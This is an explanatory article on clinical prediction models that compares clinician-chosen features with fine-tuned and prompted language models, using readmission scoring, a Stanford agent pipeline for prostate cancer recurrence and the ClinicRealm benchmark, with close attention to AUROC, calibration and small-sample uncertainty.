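# Expert features and fine-tuned language models in clinical decision support

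## Two ways to build a clinical prediction tool and how they are scored

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, an alert or a suggestion about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to detect sepsis early, judge whether a cancer is likely to return, or decide which patients need a phone call after going home. Some of these tools use features (input variables) that clinicians chose based on their knowledge of the disease. Others adapt a language model, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text or sometimes on medical records, to the medical task. A growing number combine the two. Many studies have compared these approaches, with mixed results, partly because each approach suits different data and partly because the studies do not all measure the same thing.

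A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is going home after six days in hospital with heart failure. She was admitted as an emergency and had visited the emergency department twice in the six months before that. A good forecast of whether she will be back in hospital within 30 days would be useful, because American hospitals pay a financial penalty if too many of their patients return that soon, and a nurse's visit or an early clinic appointment can sometimes prevent a return. Her electronic record includes structured records, which hold codes and numbers for diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and dates, and clinical notes, which hold free text. In one of the notes, a nurse has written that the patient lives alone and mixes up her tablets.

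### Variables that clinicians name

The LACE index, the simplest version of the expert route, fits on a card. It adds up points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other serious or long-term conditions) and emergency visits in the previous six months. The woman gets four points for her six days in hospital, three for arriving as an emergency, two for heart failure and two for the earlier visits, for a total of 11 out of 19. A score of 10 or more commonly counts as high risk. The Canadian researchers who devised the index collected 48 variables on 4,812 patients leaving 11 Ontario hospitals, and only these four independently predicted death or an unplanned return.

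The points come from a logistic regression, the simplest kind of trained model. A trained model here is a conventional statistical or machine-learning model that developers fit to local patients whose outcomes they already know. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting it means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The fitted model is easy to inspect. In the Ontario data, each extra LACE point raised the odds of an unplanned readmission by 18%, so a patient with 11 points has about 2.3 times the odds of a patient with six.

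Logistic regression gives a feature the same weight for every patient unless someone adds a term by hand, for example to make an emergency visit count for more in older patients. Gradient boosting removes this restriction by building a few hundred small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts patients by splits on single columns, such as whether they had more than one emergency visit and then whether their kidney function is above some value. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum over all the trees. This suits hospital tables because their columns have unrelated units, risk often jumps at a threshold, the effect of one variable depends on another, and many values are missing because clinicians don't order every test for every patient. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) bases its case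 for boosted trees on their handling of interactions and missing values.

Someone still has to fill in the columns. A database query can fetch the length of stay, but the confusion over tablets is recorded in a sentence that a person has to find. LACE leaves such information out. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a 2025 review, lists social support, medication adherence, cognition and depression among the factors the index omits, and warns that it may therefore underestimate risk in older patients, such as our invented woman.

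### A record that goes into a pretrained model

In the other approach, instead of listing variables, developers give the record more or less as it stands to a language model. The model's weights, usually billions of them, have already been adjusted by training it to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of text.

The simplest option is zero-shot use, in which the developers give a language model the woman's discharge summary and instruct it to estimate her chance of readmission, without supplying any labelled examples. This requires no local training data, but it also means the resulting percentage has not been calibrated to how often such patients return to this hospital.

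A second use of the language model is to produce features for a separate trained model, which makes the prediction. The language model converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers (768 is a common length) that represents the text's content, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These numbers contain a good deal of information, but no single one represents anything a clinician could name.

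Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself, by continuing its training on patients whose outcomes are known so that its output moves towards the right answer for this particular task. Retraining every weight of a large model takes more computing power than most hospitals have, so most developers use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A layer of the network multiplies its input *a* by a large table of weights W. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)*a* and training changes only B and A. With the sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a width of 4,096 and a rank of eight, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. However, the correction can shift the layer's output along only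 eight directions out of 4,096. This seems to be enough for a narrow task, since low-rank adaptation matched or beat full fine-tuning in the original experiments. It saves memory and computing time but still needs labelled patient data, which is often scarcer than computing resources.

In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) used both approaches to predict readmission. They worked with the same 422,622 adult admissions from one American centre, 20.1% of which were followed by another admission within 30 days. One version used a small clinical language model to turn the titles of each patient's diagnoses and procedures into embeddings. The other used 23,430 named columns, which the researchers built with the help of expert classifications of diseases, procedures and drugs. These classifications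 add knowledge that the raw codes lack. For example, E11.9 and E11.65 both denote type 2 diabetes, but a program treats them as unrelated labels unless a disease hierarchy connects them.

With boosted trees, the named columns had a slightly higher AUROC than the embeddings, 0.741 against 0.736. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who came back has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) With logistic regression, the embeddings scored higher, 0.716 against 0.705. Najafi and colleagues explain that trees split on one column at a time, which is meaningful when the column represents one thing but less so when it is an embedding coordinate that mixes many things. They also report a gain of 0.028 for boosted trees from a resampling test, but the smaller figure is safer to use because their own listed scores differ by only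 0.005.

Both versions shared 93 administrative and demographic features, such as age, length of stay, type of admission and insurance, and I think these are more telling.

 On its own that block reached 0.699, so most of what either version achieved came from columns that any hospital already has.

Neither version used the notes. Najafi and colleagues collect several results from teams that did, including an AUROC of 0.72 for a language model on discharge narratives, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for conventional models on structured data. But these teams studied different subsets of patients, usually those with a discharge summary on file, so their scores can't be put in a single ranking.

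A hybrid pipeline divides the work among a language model, a trained model or rule set, and clinicians. In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, the language model only turns free text into yes-or-no and categorical variables, and boosted trees make the prediction. For the woman with heart failure, the nurse's sentence would become two entries in a table.

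### Where clinicians' knowledge comes in

Clinicians can contribute whether a tool uses expert features or a fine-tuned language model, so "experts against language models" is a poor description of the choice. They can choose the variables, extract them from the record, write rules around the model, review its errors during development, and make the final decision about the patient, though they do some of these tasks better than others.

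*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no correlation with survival, but the variables the doctors had coded did predict it when combined in a regression. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining the information.

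Extraction can go wrong when two doctors mean different things by the same word. In Leeds around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program that calculated the probabilities of seven causes of acute abdominal pain. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999), they checked every candidate item for disagreement between observers and dropped those that clinicians interpreted differently. The program did markedly worse when they replaced the probabilities from real patients with clinicians' estimates.

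A rule can be a single instruction, such as to send no readmission alert for someone entering a hospice. Rules can also make up the whole system. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PEIRS, a program with about 950 rules for commenting on laboratory results, which pathologists maintained themselves. Review during development is less visible but can change the features. In *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026), people who studied a readmission model's errors had it count phrases such as "ambulating without assistance" as well as single words.

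Whether a clinician or a formula should make the final decision is contested. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of a formula, and found hardly any in which the clinicians did better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and eight favoured the clinicians, who often had more information than the formula. Meehl's example of when to overrule the formula was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the formula wins almost by definition, because a rule that maximises average success will win any contest scored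 by averages. He also stresses that the result depends on having a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can process. Language models have greatly relaxed the second condition. The nurse's remark about the tablets was once, like the broken leg, something only a person could take into account, but it can now be a column in the data.

While statisticians fitted formulas, other researchers tried to write down experts' reasoning. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, chose antibiotics using hand-written if-then rules. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases is very few, and agreement with specialists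 is a weaker test than patients' recovery. The planned trial on the wards never took place, and according to the project's own retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. The Leeds program outperformed senior clinicians on 304 patients but still saw little routine use; even the later desktop version took five minutes per patient. Today's mixed systems combine both approaches, with a language model doing much of the reading and typing that made the early systems slow.

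### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, 5% of whom will have the outcome. The software raises an alarm when a patient's predicted risk is above a decision threshold that the hospital picks. At that threshold, the model flags 80% of the patients who will have the outcome (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
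|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| No alarm | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 400 out of 1,825, or 22%. It is this low, even though both error rates look reasonable, because the 15% false positive rate applies to patients without the outcome, who outnumber those with it 19 to 1. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be 57% if 20% of patients had the outcome and 5% if 1% did.

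This is why a model with a good AUROC can still produce an unusable alert. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on how rare the outcome is. If scores follow the usual bell curves, the model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.91, yet nearly four in five of its alarms are false. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two sample scores for detecting patients whose condition is about to worsen. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches 85% of events at the threshold considered, but only 11% of its alarms are right, and staff must answer 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70% of events, but 30% of its alarms are right, and staff answer only six calls a day. A ward would probably prefer the second, despite its lower AUROC. Real wards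 face a similar trade-off. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, an extra alarm criterion on a 24-bed unit caught one more true event every ten days but set off about 14 more alarms.

Many researchers therefore recommend AUPRC for rare outcomes. It is the area under the curve of precision (another name for positive predictive value) against sensitivity, across all thresholds. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, disagree because AUPRC ignores patients the model correctly does not flag and depends on how common the outcome is. A model with no predictive ability scores roughly the prevalence, so the 0.441 of Najafi and colleagues' best model can be interpreted only alongside their 20% readmission rate. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of ranking but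 add that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful, a point on which they are close to Romero-Brufau and colleagues.

Whether an alarm is worth raising depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Van Calster and colleagues show that acting at a predicted risk of 10% amounts to accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. The model in the table produces about 3.6 false alarms for each true one, which is a small burden if an alarm means a phone call to the woman at home but a large one if it means an operation. This reasoning only works if the predicted risks are calibrated, meaning that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the outcome. AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank patients, so it cannot detect poor calibration. Dividing every prediction by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no patient would ever reach the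 10% threshold.

In *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, 18.4% of those with a LACE score of ten or more had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. But the low-scoring group was so much larger that it accounted for nearly 60% of the readmissions.

### Leakage and tests in other hospitals

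Data leakage can inflate all of these scores. It occurs when a model's inputs contain information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. A discharge summary that a doctor amended after the woman's return would reveal the outcome, and a language model given the whole text would use that information. Subtler cases are common. Hospital coders usually complete the billing diagnoses after a patient has left, so a tool that runs on the day of discharge may lack some of the codes that Najafi and colleagues used. Leakage can also occur between training and testing if one of a patient's admissions is used to fit the model and another to score it. Najafi and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of a patient's admissions in the same set.

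Their test patients still came from the same hospital as their training patients, so this was an internal validation. External validation tests a model on patients from another place, period or setting. In an external validation on a million discharged patients in Ontario, LACE had an AUROC of 0.684, close to the original 0.70. The Leeds program ran into problems at other hospitals. Hasman reports that these hospitals received a different mix of patients, which changed how likely each diagnosis was before the examination, and that their clinicians understood some of the terms differently. Using the program under those conditions could be dangerous, and the clinicians needed training before it worked properly.

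## Oncologists' features and fine-tuned models for predicting prostate cancer recurrence

Reading patients' charts by hand is probably the most labor-intensive contribution clinicians can make to a prediction model. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University measured how much this work improves predictions of prostate cancer recurrence. Oncologists and data scientists spent about a year turning biopsy reports into a table of named features. The group compared these with features produced by a chain of AI agents and with text representations from language models, one of which they had fine-tuned on pathology reports. The oncologists' features gave the best predictions and the agents' features did almost as well, but adding the fine-tuned model's representations to a few columns of basic data did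 not improve predictions. The study had only 147 patients, 11 of whom had a recurrence, so the ranking is very uncertain even though the scores are reported to three decimal places.

### The patients and the oncologists' features

Prostate cells release a protein called PSA (prostate-specific antigen) into the blood. After a surgeon removes the prostate, or radiation destroys the tumour, the PSA level should fall and stay low. A later rise, known as biochemical failure, is usually the earliest sign that the cancer has returned. Wang and colleagues tried to predict which men would have a biochemical failure within five years, using information recorded before treatment. After radiation, they counted a failure if PSA rose at least 2 ng/mL above its lowest level. After surgery, which should leave almost no PSA, they counted a failure if the level reached 0.4 ng/mL and then rose again.

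The men were treated at the Stanford Cancer Institute between 2005 and 2015. Each needed a PSA result from more than five years after treatment, so that patients who stopped coming would not be counted as cured. Each also needed a pre-treatment biopsy report covering the 12 standard sampling sites, and could have had only one treatment, surgery or radiation, within the five years. These criteria left 147 men, of whom 11 (7.5%) had a recurrence. The one-treatment rule excluded 21 men who had surgery and then radiation, almost twice the number of recurrences in the study. It may also have excluded men whose doctors treated a recurrence promptly, since a rising PSA is a common reason for a second treatment.

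Most of the oncologists' features came from the biopsy reports. In a standard biopsy, a urologist takes 12 thin cores of tissue, a medial and a lateral one from the apex, middle and base of each side of the prostate. A pathologist grades the most common and second most common growth patterns in a core from 1 to 5, then adds the two grades to get the Gleason score. The order of the grades matters because a 4 + 3 tumour is more aggressive than a 3 + 4 tumour, although both score 7.

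The team met every two weeks for over a year and read doctors' notes together to see how an oncologist uses them. The oncologists named the concepts that matter for recurrence, then turned each one into columns. For example, they knew that tumour volume in the biopsy predicts recurrence, so they represented it by the percentage of prostate regions with any cancer and the percentage of each core's length that cancer occupied. For every core, they also recorded the grade and the share of tumour with the aggressive patterns 4 and 5. The team used only notes from before treatment so that the outcome was not visible during extraction.

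### Why simple text rules failed

A program that searched the reports for fixed patterns worked for tumour stage and the highest Gleason score, but not for the core-by-core features.

A rule that takes the number before a percent sign can find the percentage of a core that cancer occupies in a report that says "COMPRISING 50% OF THE CORE". Another report in the cohort gives only the Gleason score and the length of the cancer, "1.0 CM", so a program would have to find the length of the core in a different, denser part of the report and divide the cancer's length by it. Some reports measure in centimetres and others in millimetres, and one man's report gave the cancer in millimetres and the core in centimetres.

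The rule also has to match each result to the right core. Pathologists named the regions differently, sampled different numbers of them, and separated the entries with different characters or none. Some wrote a single line for several cores with the same result, so a program designed for one line per core would fill in one column and leave the others empty. Reports on slides from other hospitals had different layouts. Negative results are also hard for a rule to handle, because "no adenocarcinoma" contains the word for the cancer and "no significant abnormality" doesn't mention cancer, but both mean 0%.

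A programmer could write a rule for any one of these problems, but a single report can combine several, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a person had to read each report. Even the oncologists needed help from the pathologists who write such reports to interpret some of the wording.

### How the SNOW agents build a feature table

Wang and colleagues then designed SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow) to imitate this process. Each agent in SNOW is a large language model that does one task and passes its output to the next agent.

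The discovery agent reads a collection of notes and proposes features that could help predict the outcome, leaving out anything already in the structured records. It writes a definition and extraction instructions for each feature. The extraction agent follows these instructions on one note at a time. The validation agent then compares a sample of the extracted values with the notes and returns one of four verdicts: keep the feature, drop it, extract it again under new instructions, or send it to a post-processing agent, which does jobs such as relabelling categories. After re-extraction or post-processing, the feature goes back to the validation agent, and this repeats until the verdict is to keep or drop it. The last agent writes short Python programs for features that summarise others, such as the highest Gleason score in any region.

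On the project page for *SNOW*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) trace one feature through the loop, the percentage of the left medial apex core that cancer occupies. The first instructions told the extraction agent to look for phrases that state a percentage, and it returned missing values for reports that gave only a length. The validation agent detected this and added an instruction to divide the length of the cancer by the length of the core. In the second round, the model gave a value of 250% instead of 25% for a man with 2 mm of cancer in a 0.8 cm core, because it divided 2 by 0.8 without converting the units. The new instructions told the model to double-check its calculations and capped every value at 100%. After the third round, three of the 147 values were missing, all the others were between 0 and 100%, and the validation agent accepted the feature.

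The instruction to cap percentages at 100% is risky. If the extraction agent repeated the unit mistake, a core that was 25% cancer would come out as 250%, and the cap would change that to 100%. The opposite mistake would produce 2.5%, which a range check would not catch. The validation agent reads only a sample of notes, so a few such errors could remain.

The final table has 16 named features. Five of them repeat across 14 regions of the prostate, which makes 81 columns. Most are close to what the oncologists chose, such as the Gleason grades and the extent of cancer in each region. Others are the volume of the prostate and the presence of intraductal carcinoma, a growth pattern linked to worse outcomes. The instruction for intraductal carcinoma is to enter 1 if the phrase appears anywhere in the region descriptions. Followed literally, this would also give a 1 to a report that rules the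 condition out, the same negation problem that made the text rules fail. The table also includes the PSA level before the biopsy, although the baseline data already contained a PSA value and the discovery agent was supposed to avoid such duplicates.

An oncologist can spot these flaws by reading the table, which would be impossible with an embedding. However, the first paper's claim that SNOW needs no clinical expertise is too strong, because the team designed the agents after spending a year doing the same work with oncologists on the same patients.

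### How the feature sets scored

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of model for every feature set, a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They divided the 147 men at random into three groups of 49, fitted the model on two groups and calculated the AUROC on the third, rotating until each group had served as the test. They chose the strength of the penalty by a further three-way split of the training data, so the test patients had no influence on it. They repeated the procedure with 50 random splits and averaged the results.

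The baseline features were demographic and socioeconomic data, the highest PSA before treatment, and the Charlson index, a standard score for a patient's other illnesses. In the first version of the 2025 paper, the other feature sets were added to this baseline.

The group has published the comparison three times, with different numbers each time. *Patient-Level Clinical Expertise Enhances Prostate Cancer Recurrence Predictions with Machine Learning* (Vallon, Panjwani et al., 2022) compared the oncologists' features with automatic text processing before SNOW existed. The 2025 paper added SNOW, and the team later revised that paper.

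| Features | 2022 preprint | 2025 paper, first version | 2025 paper, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured baseline only | – | 0.691 ± 0.079 | lower than SNOW |
| Automatic text representations | 0.74 | none of 14 beat the baseline | all six lower than SNOW |
| Language model with experts' instructions | – | 0.732 ± 0.051 | lower than SNOW |
| SNOW agents | – | 0.761 ± 0.046 | 0.767 ± 0.041 |
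| Oncologists' features | 0.80 | 0.771 ± 0.036 | 0.762 ± 0.026 |

In the first version, the oncologists' features raised the AUROC by 0.080 over the baseline, but it is hard to tell how much of this gain required a year of work. The baseline leaves out tumour stage and Gleason score, which a urologist would look at first and which the team could extract with simple text rules. The natural comparison for the core-by-core features would have been the baseline plus stage and the highest Gleason score, but the first version does not report this model.

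The score of 0.732 is for a language model that extracted the oncologists' list of features using detailed written instructions, including when to divide one length by another. Surprisingly, it did worse than SNOW, which had to work out such instructions for itself. One possible reason is that SNOW checked its values and tried again, while the expert-prompted model read each note once. The difference could also be chance. Wang and colleagues had hand-extracted values for all 147 men, so they could have counted both systems' errors, but the first paper compares only the predictions made from the features.

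Expert-prompted extraction has done well elsewhere. Dykstra, Tsao and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotyping Prostate Cancer in a National Health System Using Large Language Models*, wrote prompts for 30 variables and tested them on reports from more than 130 Veterans Affairs facilities in the United States. On biopsy reports, the language models gave the right total number of cores 98.0% of the time and the right number of cores with cancer 95.0% of the time. These counts are easier to extract than a percentage for each named region. The models did worse on metastases in CT reports. About one in ten of the metastases they reported was wrong, largely because the radiologists' wording was ambiguous.

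In the revised paper, SNOW performs slightly better than the oncologists, but the authors call the two indistinguishable, which is the better description. The revised version also reports that SNOW took 12 hours to run and needed five hours of clinician oversight, about one forty-eighth of the expert time that the manual work required. That implies roughly 240 hours of expert time for 147 patients. Five hours is very little, but the first version had described the system as working without any human intervention. In other systems, such as HACHI, clinicians direct the agent throughout.

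The revised paper also adds a much larger test of SNOW, on 2,084 patients with a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps normally but fills poorly. Their records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Without any tuning for the new disease, SNOW's features reached an AUROC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year, beating both the baseline and the text representations. This is good evidence that the workflow carries over to another disease, but it is not an external validation of the prostate model. None of the three versions reports a test of that model at another hospital. The heart failure test also doesn't compare SNOW with clinicians, because extracting features by hand for so many patients was not feasible.

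### Why the fine-tuned model and the other embeddings added nothing

The 14 text methods in the first version received the same biopsy reports that the oncologists read, along with one clinical note per patient. Six counted words and short phrases. Four used embeddings from BERT or related language models, which are older and smaller, and two used commercial embedding models from OpenAI. The last two used Mistral-7B, an openly available language model with about seven billion weights, which the team fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation on 16,872 pathology reports from other patients.

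The team fine-tuned the model to predict the next word of a report. This adapts the model to the language of pathology but uses no information about who had a recurrence. The team then used the fine-tuned model's embedding of each man's text, which is its internal representation of that text, as input to the logistic regression. The study therefore did not test a language model fine-tuned to predict recurrence, and 11 recurrences would hardly have been enough to do so.

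The text contained the information, so the result still needs an explanation. A training set with two thirds of the men has 98 patients, about seven of whom had a recurrence, while a typical BERT embedding has 768 columns. With more columns than patients, a logistic regression can almost always find weights that perfectly separate the seven men from the other 91. It could do this equally well if someone assigned the seven recurrences at random, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the columns contain useful information.

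Individual columns can also mislead. If a column contains only random numbers, its AUROC in a training set of this size will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. About 4% of such columns, or about 33 out of 768, will have an AUROC of at least 0.73 or at most 0.27. These columns look as informative as a real risk factor in the training set but don't predict recurrence in the test patients.

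The penalty on the weights is meant to limit this damage, but the team chose its strength using validation groups of about 33 men with two or three recurrences each, so the choice was noisy. They also compressed the embeddings into fewer columns with singular value decomposition, which keeps the combinations of columns that vary most between reports. Biopsy reports may well vary most in their layout, their length and the hospital that wrote them. These differences made the text rules fail, and they probably have little to do with recurrence.

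The number of columns can't be the full explanation, since SNOW's table has 81, also too many for seven recurrences. However, nearly all of SNOW's columns measure how much cancer there is or how aggressive it looks, so a higher value should mean a higher risk in almost every one. A penalised regression can spread small weights over all of them and produce something like an overall severity score. Dawes's paper on improper linear models is best known for the related result that adding up well-chosen variables with crude weights predicts nearly as well as a carefully fitted formula. The knowledge of which variables matter, and in which direction, comes from decades of earlier patients and doesn't have to be learned from these 11.

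The dissertation *On data, modeling, and clinically aligned predictive models in healthcare* (Vallon, 2024) presents the prostate study as a proof of concept for expert-guided features. Vallon also found that models of prostate cancer outcomes can behave in ways that contradict clinical experience, and that adding constraints to prevent this did not reduce their performance.

Embeddings are less of a disadvantage with more data. They nearly matched named columns in the far larger readmission study by Najafi and colleagues, and models pretrained on patient records have produced useful embeddings for other large cohorts. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attributed the embeddings' weaker results to the small sample and planned a larger test. In that test, on the heart failure patients, SNOW still beat the text representations, so sample size may explain only part of the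 gap.

### What 11 recurrences can and cannot support

About four men in a test group of 49 have a recurrence. Pairing each of these four with each of the other 45 men gives 180 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the man with the recurrence higher. If the model ranks all four above everyone else, the AUROC is 1. If it ranks three at the top and one at the very bottom, it gets 135 pairs right, and the AUROC is 0.75. One misranked patient can therefore change the AUROC by up to 0.25.

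On this scale, the gap of 0.010 between SNOW and the oncologists in the first version is less than two pairs out of 180. The gap of 0.080 between the oncologists' features and the baseline is about 14 pairs, the same change as ranking one man with a recurrence above 14 more of the 45 others.

Averaging over three test groups and 50 random splits smooths out some of the noise, but all the splits reuse the same patients. Over the whole cohort, each man with a recurrence accounts for about one eleventh of the AUROC, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise it by about 0.09, which is more than the oncologists' gain over the baseline.

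The ± figures in the first version measure how much the AUROC varied across the 50 ways the researchers split these 147 men. They do not measure how much the result would change with another 147 men, which is the uncertainty that matters to a hospital considering the model. Running 5,000 splits would estimate the average more precisely but would not add any recurrences to the data. Treating the 50 splits as separate experiments would put the oncologists' features more than six standard errors ahead of the baseline, but the splits are not independent, because they all include the same 11 men.

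A rough calculation gives the missing uncertainty. For each man with a recurrence, the model ranks some share of the 136 recurrence-free men below him, and the AUROC is the average of these 11 shares. When an AUROC is near 0.77, the shares typically have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so their average has a standard error of about 0.28/√11, or 0.08. The oncologists' 0.771 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.94, and the baseline's 0.691 is well inside it. Comparing two models on the same men can be more precise than this interval suggests, because a man who is hard to rank is often hard for both. Estimating that precision requires resampling the patients, and the first version reports only results from repeated splitting.

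The study found no clear difference between SNOW and the oncologists, but with only eleven recurrences it would probably have missed a fairly large one, so it can't establish that SNOW is as good. Eleven recurrences are also far too few to check calibration. The oncologists' gain over the baseline is easier to believe, because doctors already had good reason to expect that tumour grade and extent would predict recurrence. The size of that gain is still very uncertain, as is the ranking of the methods between the baseline and the oncologists.

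The AUROC for the oncologists' features fell from 0.80 to 0.771 to 0.762 across successive publications. The oncologists finished extracting the features in 2021, so the drop presumably came from changes in the analysis. The total drop is almost four times the gap between SNOW and the oncologists in the first version.

### Expert selection with thousands of patients

If expert features help mainly because events are scarce, their advantage should shrink in a larger cohort. An earlier experiment at Johns Hopkins University fits this pattern, although the experts had a more limited role. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) used 7,777 records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to predict which patients with severe asthma would die in hospital. They tested whether clinical knowledge could make a model simpler without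 making it less accurate.

They first had a program search for triplets, each consisting of a laboratory value, a prescription or procedure, and the next value of the same test. The program labelled each triplet by whether the value rose, fell or stayed the same, and scored it by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about whether the patient survived. The formula adds up P(x, y) log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] over all combinations of label x and outcome y. The score is zero when label and outcome are unrelated, and here it is at most log 2, or about 0.69. In a made-up example by Roe and colleagues, 25 of 37 patients with an unchanged value survived but only 5 of 32 with a falling value did, giving a score of 0.115.

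Three members of the team then reviewed all 753 triplets and kept the 82 that made clinical sense for asthma. The statistical score predicted their choices poorly. They kept only four of the 20 highest-scoring prescription triplets and none of the ten highest-scoring procedure triplets. The 82 triplets involved 11 laboratory tests. Roe and colleagues compared models built on these 11 tests with models built on the 42 tests with the highest statistical scores.

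Accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for logistic regression was 0.64 with either set of tests, and it fell from 0.69 to 0.68 for gradient boosting and from 0.63 to 0.62 for a neural network. The models became simpler. Each test contributed 240 inputs (five summary statistics for each of 48 hours), and the number of inputs with a non-zero weight in the logistic regression fell by 42%, from 1,058 to 614. But no clinician could check 614 weights by eye, whereas the LACE index has four variables.

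Tests chosen by clinical judgment outperformed the same number or more chosen by statistics alone. The experts' 11 tests scored higher than the top 16 from the automatic ranking in all three models, by 0.04 for logistic regression, 0.02 for gradient boosting and 0.01 for the neural network. Adding age, sex and ethnicity made a bigger difference, raising the logistic regression's score from 0.64 to 0.73 with the full set of tests and to 0.72 with the experts' set.

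Nearly half of the patients in this dataset died, far more than is usual in intensive care, so either the cohort was unusual or the team had balanced the sample. More importantly, the Johns Hopkins experts could only choose among existing columns, while the Stanford oncologists created new ones by reading reports. The Boston data came entirely from intensive care and lacked the lung function tests that doctors use to assess asthma in outpatient clinics, and no selection from the available laboratory tests could make up for that.

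## ClinicRealm, a benchmark of language models and trained models on hospital data

The Stanford oncologists worked for a year on the records of 147 men. A hospital with no labelled patients and no oncologists to spare can, at much lower cost, give each record to a general-purpose language model and ask for a probability. In early 2025 the published evidence was firmly against doing this. A year later, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *ClinicRealm* that prompted language models had overtaken fine-tuned ones on clinical notes. On structured records, the prompted models beat conventional models trained on ten patients, but not the best conventional models trained on thousands. The improvement is real, but the benchmark measures it only roughly. Each test set has 200 patients, one of the main tasks is to recognise a death that has already happened, and none of the conventional models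 received expert features.

### The evidence in early 2025

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient boosting on two tasks. The first was to predict which inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home within 24 hours. The second was to predict from the triage record which emergency patients in Boston would be in intensive care within 24 hours. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.847 on the first task and 0.894 on the second. GPT-4 scored 0.629 and 0.602, and GPT-3.5 was close to chance on both. Adding five similar patients with known outcomes to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores only to 0.638 and 0.610.

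The Vanderbilt task was hard for a language model. Apart from a few demographic variables, its inputs came from the audit log, an automatic record of how staff use the electronic chart. Medical text is unlikely to explain what patterns of chart use mean for a patient's discharge, so pretraining on text probably helps little, while a tree model can learn the relationship from local data. Brown and colleagues had also picked the 15 audit-log features that mattered most to a boosted-tree model, a choice that favours tree models.

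ClinicRealm evaluated the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.25. GPT-4 scored 0.251 on the discharge task, so its probabilities were about as useful as that constant guess. The trees scored 0.134. The Brier score can also make a useless model look good when the outcome is rare. On the intensive care task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.060, far better than GPT-4's 0.219, although it ranked patients barely better than chance.

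*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already compared a wide range of language models with conventional ones, and Brown and colleagues said their own results were in line with it. Zhu and colleagues cite both papers as examples of the prevailing view that language models are worse at this kind of prediction. Newer models have since replaced the ones Brown and colleagues tested, and GPT-4 was already better than GPT-3.5 in most of their experiments.

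### What Zhu and colleagues compared

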